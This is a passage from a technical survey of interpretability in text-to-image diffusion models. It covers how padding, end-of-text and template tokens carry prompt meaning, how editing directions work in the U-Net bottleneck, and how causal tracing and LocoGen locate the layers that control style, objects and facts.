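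The findings on layout are compatible with those of Hertz and colleagues, who had already found that copying cross-attention maps at every step can block an edit. Copying these maps is enough to preserve a layout in Imagen, but it is not necessary in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where copying self-attention maps preserves the layout with less interference from the old prompt. How much self-attention contributes to leaked colors is still unknown, because Liu and colleagues tested edits of single objects and did not measure leakage between objects.

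## What end-of-text, padding and template tokens carry

Stable Diffusion 1 receives 77 text vectors for every prompt, however short. For "a blue bird", one vector is for a start token, three are for the words, and the other 73 are for an end-of-text token repeated to fill the sequence. Other generators fill the space with a separate padding token, and some newer ones add tokens from a chat template. Some of these tokens carry much of the prompt's meaning, even though none of them stands for a word in it. The attention maps for the words do not include what these tokens contribute.

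### Why the end token contains the whole prompt

CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which keeps each token from drawing on later ones, so the start token has the same vector for every prompt. The end token comes after all the words and can draw on every one of them. *ReFACT* (2023) explains that CLIP's training made the end token's vector similar to the vector of the matching image, so this one vector had to summarize the caption. Because T5 has no causal mask, any of its tokens can include information from the rest of the prompt.

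The repeated end tokens come later still, so they also have access to all the words. Language models normally mask such padding so that it has no effect, but Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion's text encoder does not. The copies are largely redundant. In *STEDiff*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion a single end token from "a man riding a bicycle" and got a picture similar to the one from the full prompt. They also found that later copies differ increasingly from the first, and that the difference grows faster for complex prompts.

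### Switching the end tokens of two prompts

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested whether the words or the end tokens influence the image more. They used 3,000 pairs of prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two thirds were short, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and the rest were longer sentences. They encoded both prompts in each pair and swapped all the end-token vectors, so the model received the words of one prompt followed by the end tokens of the other.

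The images matched the prompt that supplied the end tokens better than the prompt that supplied the words, with CLIP scores of 0.276 and 0.236. The scores on BLIP-VQA, the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" for questions such as "a blue bird?", were 0.44 and 0.33. Images from unaltered prompts scored 0.90, so the images made with switched end tokens often matched neither prompt well.

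The end tokens mainly determined the object and its shape, while some colors and textures still followed the words. For example, the words "a brown chair" with the end tokens of "a blue bird" gave a partly brown bird. Yi and colleagues explain this by the order in which the picture forms. The end tokens set the bird's outline in the first few steps, which leaves no place for a chair, but the bird can still be brown.

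In a second test, Yi and colleagues kept either the end-token vectors or the word vectors and replaced the others with zeros. The BLIP-VQA score was 0.75 with only the end tokens and 0.54 with only the words. The number of end tokens may explain part of their influence. When they repeated the words to fill more of the sequence, the images moved back toward the prompt that supplied the words. But this change both removed end tokens and added copies of the words, so it does not separate the two effects.

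They also switched the end tokens' keys and values separately.

| What came from the other prompt's end tokens | BLIP-VQA, prompt that supplied the words | BLIP-VQA, prompt that supplied the end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys and values | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Most of the effect therefore came from the values, which an attention map does not show.

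The end tokens act early in denoising. Switching them for only the first few of the 50 steps worked almost as well as switching them throughout. The rest of the prompt also matters less in later steps. When Yi and colleagues removed the prompt for the last 20 steps, the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) fell only from 31.0 to 30.9 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In PixArt-α, with the same sampler, it fell from 28.2 to 25.7, so the text seems to matter for longer in that model.

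Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that masking word vectors in Stable Diffusion changed the image considerably, while masking an equal number of padding vectors had almost no effect. The padding as a whole could still have a large influence, because a five-word prompt leaves about 70 end tokens, and masking five of them leaves many near-copies.

The two studies also disagree about what the tokens contribute. Yu and colleagues attribute content to the words and style to the padding, and they transfer a style by combining one prompt's words with another's padding. Yi and colleagues find that end tokens influence the object's shape. Their evidence is stronger because they scored thousands of images, whereas Yu and colleagues illustrate their claim with individual images.

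### Generating images from padding alone

*Padding Tone* (2025) examines padding in six generators. The researchers first encoded a sequence of only padding to get "clean" vectors with no information about any prompt. They then made two versions of each encoded prompt, one with the padding replaced by clean vectors and one with the words replaced. If the second version still produces the requested picture, the text encoder must have put the prompt's meaning into the padding.

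They used 500 prompts with ten starting noises each, which gave 5,000 images for every model and type of input. The table shows the distance between these images and those from the full prompt, measured by KID, a relative of FID that is more reliable for small samples. A lower KID means the images are more similar.

| Generator | Text encoder during training | KID with only the words | KID with only the padding | Where the padding carries meaning |
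|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | BERT, trained along with the image model | 0.88 | 4.53 | Text encoder |
| LLaMA-UNet | LLaMA, adapted to image generation | 7.37 | 0.48 | Text encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP, frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 | Nowhere |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP and T5, frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 | Denoising network |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | CLIP and T5, frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 | Denoising network |

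SDXL, the sixth model, also did not use its padding. The pattern suggests that text encoders learn to store meaning in padding when trained for image generation. The clearest evidence comes from LLaMA-UNet, which connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net. Its padding alone gave images closer to the originals than its words alone did. As the researchers weakened LLaMA's adaptation, fewer padding tokens carried usable information. The tokens nearest the words carried the most. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second fifth 0.23 and the third 0.17.

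The results for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL are compatible with the switching experiment because the two studies divided the tokens differently. Yi and colleagues switched every end token, including the first, while *Padding Tone* treats the first end token separately from the padding after it. Images generated from the first end token alone had a CLIP score of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, against 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 against 0.34 in SDXL. These models can do without the padding partly because the first end token already contains most of what CLIP can measure.

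In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, padding tokens carry almost no information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder, but joint attention can change them afterwards. To test this in FLUX.1, researchers ran a full prompt and an all-padding prompt side by side. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, they replaced the full prompt's word vectors with vectors from the all-padding run. This left the padding as the only part of the token sequence that could supply information about the prompt.

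The resulting images had a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for clean padding. The pooled CLIP vector, FLUX.1's other text input, probably does not explain the difference, since it would also have helped in the first test, where padding alone did little. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cozy-looking picture that did not fit the rest of the prompt well. The researchers compare these tokens to registers, positions where a network stores information for later use. They put Stable Diffusion 3 in the same category, but they report scores for this second test only for FLUX.1.

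### Padding as a carrier of color and style

FLUX.2 can take a reference picture along with an instruction, such as "draw a chair in this color". In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) found that its padding tokens pick up information from that picture. They ran pairs of edits on the 9-billion-parameter Klein version, using the same instruction but different reference pictures and noise. They then copied text activations from the first edit into the second and asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether the first picture's color, style or person appeared in the result.

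| Activations copied | Color transferred | Style transferred | Person's identity transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text tokens | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Padding only | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction tokens only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The color and style weren't in the instruction, so they must have come from the reference picture. Ge and colleagues conclude that color and style pass through the text tokens, while a person's identity passes directly between image tokens. The second claim is less certain, because the person's identity was lost in 76.7% of edits when the image tokens couldn't attend to the reference picture, but also in 45.6% when the text tokens couldn't.

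### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Some recent generators use a chat model as their text encoder and wrap each prompt in template tokens that format it as a conversation. In Alibaba's Qwen-Image, five of these tokens come after the prompt and enter the denoising transformer with it. They mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's, and are the same for every prompt. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated what these tokens do in the transformer.

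The five template tokens receive a large share of the attention that image tokens give to text. On the 553 short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark of object descriptions, their share was 76%. On a set of long prompts, which averaged 82 tokens, it was 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as the average prompt token. Such tokens are called attention sinks, and high attention alone does not show that they carry meaning.

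At first, the template tokens contain little about the prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the template tokens' vectors over 100 prompts, then replaced the original vectors with this average for 40 other prompts. The resulting images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals. The average template changed the object or the number of objects in a few images, but stronger guidance mostly corrected this.

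They next tested whether the tokens acquire meaning inside the transformer. They ran "An apple" for a single denoising step in a version of the model retrained for speed, and prevented the template tokens from attending to other parts of the sequence:

- When the template tokens could not attend to the prompt words, the apple stayed largely intact.
- When they could not attend to the image tokens, the apple disappeared once the restriction covered the first two blocks.

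Restricting only the first block had little effect. Li and colleagues infer that the prompt changes the image tokens in the first block, and that the template tokens pick up the object's identity from those image tokens in the second block. Later image layers can then get the identity from the template tokens instead of from the words in the prompt.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of a growing number of the model's 1,440 attention heads from a "banana" run into the "apple" run. When they started with the heads in which image tokens attended least to the prompt words, copying about 18% of the heads was enough to turn the apple into a banana. When they started instead with the heads in which that attention was strongest, the banana did not appear reliably, and the image drifted toward a portrait of a person, the model's default for an empty prompt.

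This shows that heads can matter for the object without attending much to its name, but copying the heads also copied image-token activations. A more specific test copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values. This disrupted the apple early but never produced a banana. The template tokens therefore help maintain the object but do not fully specify it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt words, and especially the image tokens, carry part of its identity.

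In the last 80% of the denoising steps, they also removed the heads that gave the most attention to the words. Removing 360 heads lowered the model's GenEval accuracy only from 76.1% to 74.7% and reduced the computation for joint attention by 20%. Removing 288 of these heads left accuracy at 75.5%, while removing 288 random heads reduced it to 51.3%. All heads remained active in the first fifth of the steps, so the model may still need attention to the words early on. Image quality also fell with 360 heads removed, from 9.56 to 8.76 on a score that predicts human preferences.

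Li and colleagues found similar attention patterns in two other models. Template tokens received 92% of the attention to text in FLUX.2 and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo. The head-copying experiment also gave similar results. Why these tokens take on this role is unknown.

### Reading a word's attention map

In one of the prompts with switched end tokens, Yi and colleagues found that the map for "chair" had the shape of the object from the other prompt. A method such as DAAM would locate the object correctly but attribute it to "chair", although the end tokens had determined its shape.

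Word vectors are usually more specific. *Follow the Flow* (2025) took the vectors of individual words or phrases from a longer prompt and generated images from them. In 89% of cases, the image contained no other item from that prompt. When a model combines these vectors with an end token that covers the whole prompt, a word's map can look precise even though much of the information about the object comes from elsewhere.

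Researchers can measure a word's influence by changing its vector while keeping the end, padding and template vectors fixed, then changing those vectors while keeping the word's fixed, using the same starting noise both times. *Padding Tone* warns that padding tokens that carry meaning could affect methods that assume each object's information is in its own token, including Prompt-to-Prompt, Attend-and-Excite and SynGen. These methods might have to include the padding when they adjust or copy attention maps.

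## Directions in the U-Net bottleneck that change what an image shows

The middle of a U-Net processes the image at its smallest resolution. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found that adding certain values to the activations there can make a face smile or a church look Gothic, without changing the model's weights. They named the space of these activations h-space. Their models each generate one kind of picture, such as faces or churches, and take no prompt, so the meaning of the activations cannot come from a text encoder.

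*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) describes a face model whose images have 256 × 256 pixels with three color values each, or 196,608 numbers. Its bottleneck has 512 numbers at each of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768 in total. Each denoising step has its own bottleneck activation $h_t$, and an edit adds an offset $\Delta h_t$ at some or all of the steps.

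### Editing only the predicted image

Kwon and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise. Run backward, it also converts a real photograph into starting noise from which the model can reproduce the photograph almost exactly, so the same edits work on real pictures. Each DDIM step has the form

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

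$P_t$ is the predicted clean image, written earlier as $\hat{x}_0$, and $D_t$ puts back the noise that belongs at the next level. Both depend on the noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$, but with opposite signs. If an edit shifts the estimate by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both terms, the next image changes by

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon .$$

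At level 500 of the 1,000-level schedule of Ho and colleagues, the shift contributes $-0.9648\,\Delta\epsilon$ through $P_t$ and $+0.9595\,\Delta\epsilon$ through $D_t$, which leaves only $-0.0053\,\Delta\epsilon$. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the two changes cancel, and their edited images were indeed almost identical to the originals. They therefore computed only the predicted image from the edited activation:

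$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\bigr) + D_t\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr).$$

The asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, runs the U-Net twice at every edited step, once with the offset and once without.

The small factor in the cancellation argument also multiplies the ordinary noise estimate, which weakens the argument. Collecting terms at level 500 gives $x_{t-1} = x_t/\sqrt{1-\beta_t} - 0.0053\,\epsilon_\theta$. Normal denoising also works through such small contributions, which add up over many steps, so an edit to both terms could add up too. Haas and colleagues found that it does when they added offsets to both terms, which needs only one pass per step. After adjusting the strength, they got very similar edits to those from Asyrp. In their view, Asyrp amplifies an edit but is not necessary for it. The formula is consistent with this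 view, since the asymmetric update makes the direct effect of a shift about 180 times as large at level 500.

Kwon and colleagues edit only the early steps, which determine the main content. They stop editing when the predicted image is close to the finished one by a measure of perceptual similarity, then continue with ordinary denoising and add fresh noise in the last steps to improve quality. The editing method *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on the same three phases.

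### Tests of whether directions are shared

An offset that represents "smiling" should work on any face. Kwon and colleagues optimized one for a single face, and adding it to other faces made them smile too. An offset optimized for the noise estimate instead of the bottleneck distorted the other faces. The average of the offsets for 20 images worked almost as well as the individual offsets.

Multiplying the offset by a larger number gave a broader smile. A negative number removed the smile, although training had used only positive ones. Adding the offsets for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" together changed all three attributes. To test robustness, Kwon and colleagues added random offsets as large as the one for smiling. The faces stayed realistic and changed little, whereas random changes to the noise estimate severely distorted them.

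They also tried one constant offset in place of a separate offset for each step, and the results were nearly the same for attributes common in the training data. They still preferred separate offsets because the constant one could cause small unexpected differences when an edit took the image outside the training data.

The evidence for these properties is mostly example images. A user study with 80 participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 95% of comparisons for ordinary face edits, 77% for churches, and 63% for edits such as turning a face into a Neanderthal. The study supports the quality of the edits but does not measure how often a direction fails on a new image.

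*SCALEX* (2025) reports that bottleneck activations are noisy and depend strongly on the denoising step, even though trained directions can stay consistent across steps. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) likewise describes a semantic space that changes during denoising. The activation for a face can therefore change greatly between two steps while the same offset still makes the face smile at both.

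Linear scaling may also have a limit. In *FLUID*, a method for disguising faces, Park, Shaheryar and colleagues (2025) observed that the activations lie close to the surface of a sphere, so adding an offset in a straight line moves an activation off it. They suspect that straight-line edits still work because the network's normalization layers push the activation back, but that some artifacts remain. Their method instead rotates the activation along the sphere, which keeps its length constant.

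### Learning a smile from CLIP or from labeled images

Kwon and colleagues find directions with a loss based on CLIP. Let $\Delta T$ be the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and $\Delta I$ the difference between its vectors for the edited and original predicted images. The loss

$$\mathcal L = 1 - \frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

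is lowest when the image changes in the direction that the words describe. A second term penalizes large changes to the image. Directly optimizing a separate offset for each step is slow, so they train a small network to produce $\Delta h_t$ from $h_t$ and $t$. Training on 1,000 images takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

Haas and colleagues use labeled examples instead of CLIP. If $h_i^+$ comes from a smiling face and $h_i^-$ from one that is not smiling, the direction is

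$$v = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (h_i^+ - h_i^-), \qquad h^{\text{edit}} = h + \gamma v .$$

For example, suppose activations had only three entries, with these invented values:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | $(3, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(2, 0, -1)$ |
| Second pair | $(2, 4, 1)$ | $(0, 2, 2)$ | $(2, 2, -1)$ |

The average difference is $v = (2, 1, -1)$. For a new face with $h = (1, 0, 2)$ and a strength of $\gamma = 0.5$, the edited activation is $(2, 0.5, 1.5)$. A strength of $-0.5$ gives $(0, -0.5, 2.5)$ and should make the face smile less. The real model's calculation uses all 32,768 entries at every step. Haas and colleagues used the difference between just one smiling and one non-smiling person, at a strength of 1/5, to add a smile to a new face.

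The middle entry differs between the pairs in the example, perhaps because the second smiling person was also older. Averaging over many pairs removes such chance differences, but it doesn't remove the effect of age if the smiling people are generally older.

Haas and colleagues labeled generated images automatically with a classifier for 40 facial attributes, then compared the images with the highest and lowest scores. A few examples were enough to find a stable smile direction in the bottleneck, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200.

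### Finding directions without labels

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Haas and colleagues applied it to the bottleneck activations of many generated faces, separately at each denoising step. Shifting the activations along several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random shifts of the same size caused only minor changes, and larger ones degraded the image. In models of churches and bedrooms, the components also changed the image, but in ways that were harder to interpret.

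These components mostly describe global differences between faces. To find smaller edits, Haas and colleagues looked for the directions in the bottleneck that most change the noise estimate for a single image. They used the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t} .$$

The Jacobian of the U-Net's output with respect to its bottleneck activations describes how small changes in the bottleneck affect the output. Its leading right singular vectors are perpendicular directions that, for a small step of fixed length, change the output most. For one face model, this matrix would have more than six billion entries, so an algorithm finds the vectors by repeated multiplication without storing the matrix. Directions found for one face opened and closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces. A mask can restrict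 the search to one region of the image. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) also finds directions for chosen regions, including ones that vary the windows of churches.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, use the bottleneck as a way of measuring changes to the noisy image $x_t$. If $J$ is now the derivative of the bottleneck activation with respect to $x_t$, they define the length of a small change $v$ by

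$$\lVert v\rVert_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v .$$

The pullback metric measures a change to the noisy image $x_t$ by how far it moves the bottleneck activation, so a change that hardly alters the pixels can still count as large. The editing directions are the leading right singular vectors of $J$, the Jacobian of the bottleneck activation with respect to $x_t$. The method then moves $x_t$ along these directions, whereas Asyrp edits the bottleneck activation directly.

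In the face, animal and flower examples in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, these directions made coarse changes at the noisiest step and finer changes at 60% of the maximum noise level. Each direction is specific to one image, but an average of directions from several images can work on more images. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), an earlier version of the work, averaged directions changed age, rotation or the furriness of animals consistently across samples.

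Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, objected that averaging fails for many interesting attributes and that strong edits require expensive repeated calculations. Their alternative learns shared directions from the start:

1. The model generates an image from random noise.
2. The program picks one of $K$ candidate directions and a strength at random, then generates a second image from the same noise with that offset in the bottleneck.
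3. A second network tries to identify the direction and the strength from the two images.

Training the directions and the second network together favors edits that are easy to tell apart. But on handwritten digits, the directions turned every image into a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the second network's guessing easy. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding a discriminator, a network trained to detect altered images, and training the directions to avoid detection.

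### Attributes that change together

A direction may change attributes other than the one it is named for. Haas and colleagues measured this by editing 100 random faces for each of five attributes and using CLIP to score how much every attribute changed. They repeated the experiment ten times.

They also tried to remove unwanted effects. If $v_1$ is the direction for glasses and $v_2$ the one for age, they subtract the part of $v_1$ that lies along $v_2$:

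$$v_{1\perp2} = v_1 - \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2 .$$

In the smile example, if age had the direction $(0,1,0)$, removing the part along it would change $(2,1,-1)$ to $(2,0,-1)$. If there are several unwanted attributes, the method removes the parts along all of their directions.

| Direction | Original: intended change | Original: largest other change | Corrected: intended change | Corrected: largest other change |
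|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before the correction, the smile, glasses and hat directions changed another attribute more than the intended one. Afterward, the intended change was the largest in every row, although the glasses direction still affected hats almost as much as glasses. The correction can remove side effects only on attributes for which researchers already have a direction. CLIP's associations may also inflate some of the side effects, for instance if it rates people with glasses as older.

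### Sparse autoencoders on the bottleneck

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate attributes that change together. In *H-space Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues trained them on the bottleneck. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that those experiments showed that changing individual features can alter the image, but that researchers still had to work out afterward what each feature meant.

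CASL, by He et al., adds supervision to match SAE features to concepts. They first trained an SAE to represent the 512 numbers at each bottleneck position with a dictionary of 65,536 features. On faces, its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the original activations. They then trained a linear map to turn the feature values into an offset for a concept such as smiling, using 1,000 real images per concept and a CLIP-based loss like Asyrp's. They took the features with the largest weights in this map as the features for the concept.

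He and colleagues compared side effects by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes, as measured by classifiers. For CASL, they used only the highest-ranked feature. The table gives means and standard deviations over 32 faces.

| Attribute | Asyrp | CASL |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 ± 2.18 | 4.47 ± 2.32 |
| Big nose | 0.94 ± 0.61 | 1.06 ± 0.61 |
| Young | 1.69 ± 1.22 | 1.82 ± 1.12 |
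| Beard | 1.74 ± 1.27 | 2.16 ± 1.08 |
| Blond hair | 1.17 ± 1.00 | 1.39 ± 1.21 |

CASL has the higher mean for all five attributes, but most differences are small compared with the variation between images. CASL adds its offset once during sampling, while Asyrp adds its offset over a range of steps, so Asyrp has more chances to alter the rest of the face.

He and colleagues also tested whether the selected features could identify a concept. A linear classifier that used only the top feature was right 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 16 features, accuracy ranged from 82% for a big nose to 99% for smiling. Information about these attributes is therefore concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, but one feature rarely captures an attribute completely. Steering with more features increased side effects relative to the intended change.

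CASL's edits do not directly test the SAE's own directions, because the offset comes from the linear map trained with CLIP rather than from the feature's decoder column. A successful smile edit shows that the feature's activity is useful for placing a learned offset, but the decoder column might not produce a smile by itself. Researchers can test decoder columns more directly with SAEs on other layers, such as those in SDXL Turbo.

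### What the bottleneck leaves out

The shortcuts in a U-Net carry information around the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues showed this by swapping all the bottleneck activations of two faces while keeping each image's noise the same. Gender and other high-level content switched, but the backgrounds stayed. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) describes inserting one image's content into another through the bottleneck, which also required adjusting the shortcut activations to match. Kwon and colleagues noticed a related limit in Asyrp, which usually changed the main object and rarely the overall style or the surroundings.

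Most of the detailed evidence comes from models trained on face images, in which the faces have a similar size and position. Each place in the 8 × 8 grid therefore usually covers the same part of the face, which may make simple averages and principal components work unusually well. Kwon and colleagues also edited images of dogs, churches and bedrooms, but left Stable Diffusion to future work because its different structure might give the bottleneck a different meaning.

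Some later results extend to text-conditioned models. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that a latent diffusion model's bottleneck activations cluster by artist, and that the clusters remain separate as noise increases. This suggests that the bottleneck contains information about style, even though Asyrp rarely changed an image's style. Park and colleagues' method also edits images in Stable Diffusion, but less consistently. The five leading directions all had similar effects with the prompt "zebras" but different effects with "chimpanzees".

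SDXL's bottleneck has a finer grid than Stable Diffusion 1's. Standard diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so researchers have to look for compact control signals elsewhere in those models.

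## Finding the layers that control objects, styles and facts

Researchers have looked beyond the U-Net's bottleneck and searched all of a model's layers for the ones that matter most to an object, a style or a fact, such as who the British monarch is. One motive is that if a few layers control a painter's style, developers could remove the style by changing only those layers. The searches often find such layers, but that doesn't show that the layers store what the model learned about the style.

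### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on language models. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", they compared three runs of Stable Diffusion:

1. The clean run uses the prompt as written.
2. The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer has his style.
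3. The restored run keeps the corrupted embedding but copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns in the third run, that layer's activations carry enough information to produce it. Basu and colleagues tested each of the U-Net's 70 layers and each layer of the text encoder at each token this way. They used 560 captions for styles, 560 for colors, 168 for objects and another set for actions.

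They computed the CLIP score between each restored image and the original caption. To set a threshold for success, they had people judge restored images for ten prompts per attribute, then took the lowest average score among the layers that these judgments confirmed as having an effect. A layer with a slightly weaker effect is therefore counted as having none.

In the U-Net, layers that could restore an attribute were spread widely, with more in the enlarging half than in the shrinking half or the middle. They also differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, color or action, while the middle cross-attention layer could restore only an action. Most of the other effective layers were self-attention layers and convolutional blocks, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

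Copying activations from the clean run into some layers could restore the picture even when noise covered the whole text embedding. Those activations evidently contained what earlier layers had computed from the clean prompt. Causal tracing therefore finds where information is present during a run, which can include layers that only pass it on.

In the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token ("Gogh" in the example) restored the picture for all four attributes. CLIP's causal mask makes this the first position that can combine "Van" with "Gogh". In language models, causal tracing had instead identified MLP layers in the middle of the network.

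### Editing the text encoder

Basu and colleagues used this result to build an editing method, DiffQuickFix. It changes a single matrix, the output projection $W$ of the first self-attention layer. For each edit $i$, let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches this matrix from the original caption, and let $v_i$ be the output that the unedited matrix $W'$ gives for a replacement caption. The method minimizes

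$$\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert Wk_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2 .$$

The first term makes the original caption produce the replacement's output, and the second keeps the matrix close to its old values. The solution needs no training:

$$W = \Bigl(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

With only one edit, the new output for any vector $q$ simplifies to

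$$Wq = W'q + \frac{k\cdot q}{\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2}\,(v-W'k).$$

If $k$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the edit moves the output for $k$ 99% of the way to $v$. The output for another vector $q$ of length 1 shifts half as much if the cosine similarity between $q$ and $k$ is 0.5, and doesn't change if $q$ is perpendicular to $k$. With several edits, the change depends only on the part of $q$ in the subspace spanned by the edited vectors. An edit to one painter can therefore affect others whose names have similar text vectors, although Basu and colleagues show examples in which removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact.

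DiffQuickFix takes less than a second, about a thousandth of the time fine-tuning needs, and it lowered CLIP scores for the removed concepts about as much as fine-tuning did. It could remove 50 artists' styles. Basu and colleagues also used it to update the model's picture of the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, who held the office at the time. The CLIP score with Trump's name fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score with Biden's rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

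The same edit did not have the intended effect when applied to any of the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers. In this encoder, causal tracing did predict where an edit would work.

### Why tracing failed on later models

A follow-up by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on other models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results to version 1.5, but SDXL and DeepFloyd IF did not. Neither had a single activation in the text encoder that could restore the picture. In the U-Net, only about 5% of SDXL's layers had an effect, and none of DeepFloyd's had a strong effect.

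Basu and colleagues concluded that the single activation occurs only when a model's sole text encoder is one CLIP encoder. SDXL has two CLIP encoders, so restoring a layer in one may leave the other corrupted. DeepFloyd uses T5, which has no causal mask, so information about the subject also reaches the tokens around it. In both cases, restoring one activation could fail even if the model as a whole represents the style normally.

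Causal tracing was also hard to use for editing because several layers in a U-Net can each restore the picture independently, so an editor would have to change all of them. Many of these layers contain nonlinear steps, which rule out a closed-form solution like the one above.

### LocoGen: giving a few layers a different prompt

The follow-up introduced another method, LocoGen, which doesn't corrupt the prompt. Most cross-attention layers receive the text vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent layers receive those for "a painting". If the picture loses Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues call those few layers "controlling layers". Causal tracing finds layers whose clean activations can bring a style back, while LocoGen finds layers where removing the artist's name from the input makes the style disappear.

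Testing every possible set of layers would take too long, so LocoGen tests only windows of adjacent layers. With 16 cross-attention layers, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, there are 15 windows of two. For styles and objects, LocoGen picks the window that most lowers the image's CLIP score with the original prompt. For facts, it picks the window that most raises the score with the new answer. Basu and colleagues then use the smallest window size that gives a large enough change.

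The table shows where each window starts. The positions are approximate because the paper gives more than one window size for some models and numbers the layers inconsistently.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 to 5 |
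| DeepFloyd IF | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Varies by prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president | 3 |

In SDXL, at most 7% of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to change an attribute. Small windows of layers also controlled attributes in DeepFloyd, but their position depended on the prompt, so not every model has a single "style layer".

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from another generator, Midjourney. Its windows match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so Basu and colleagues suggest that the architecture matters more than the training data. But a fine-tuned model may keep the window positions of the original. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net to version 1.5 but a different text encoder, and its windows for objects and facts are in different places.

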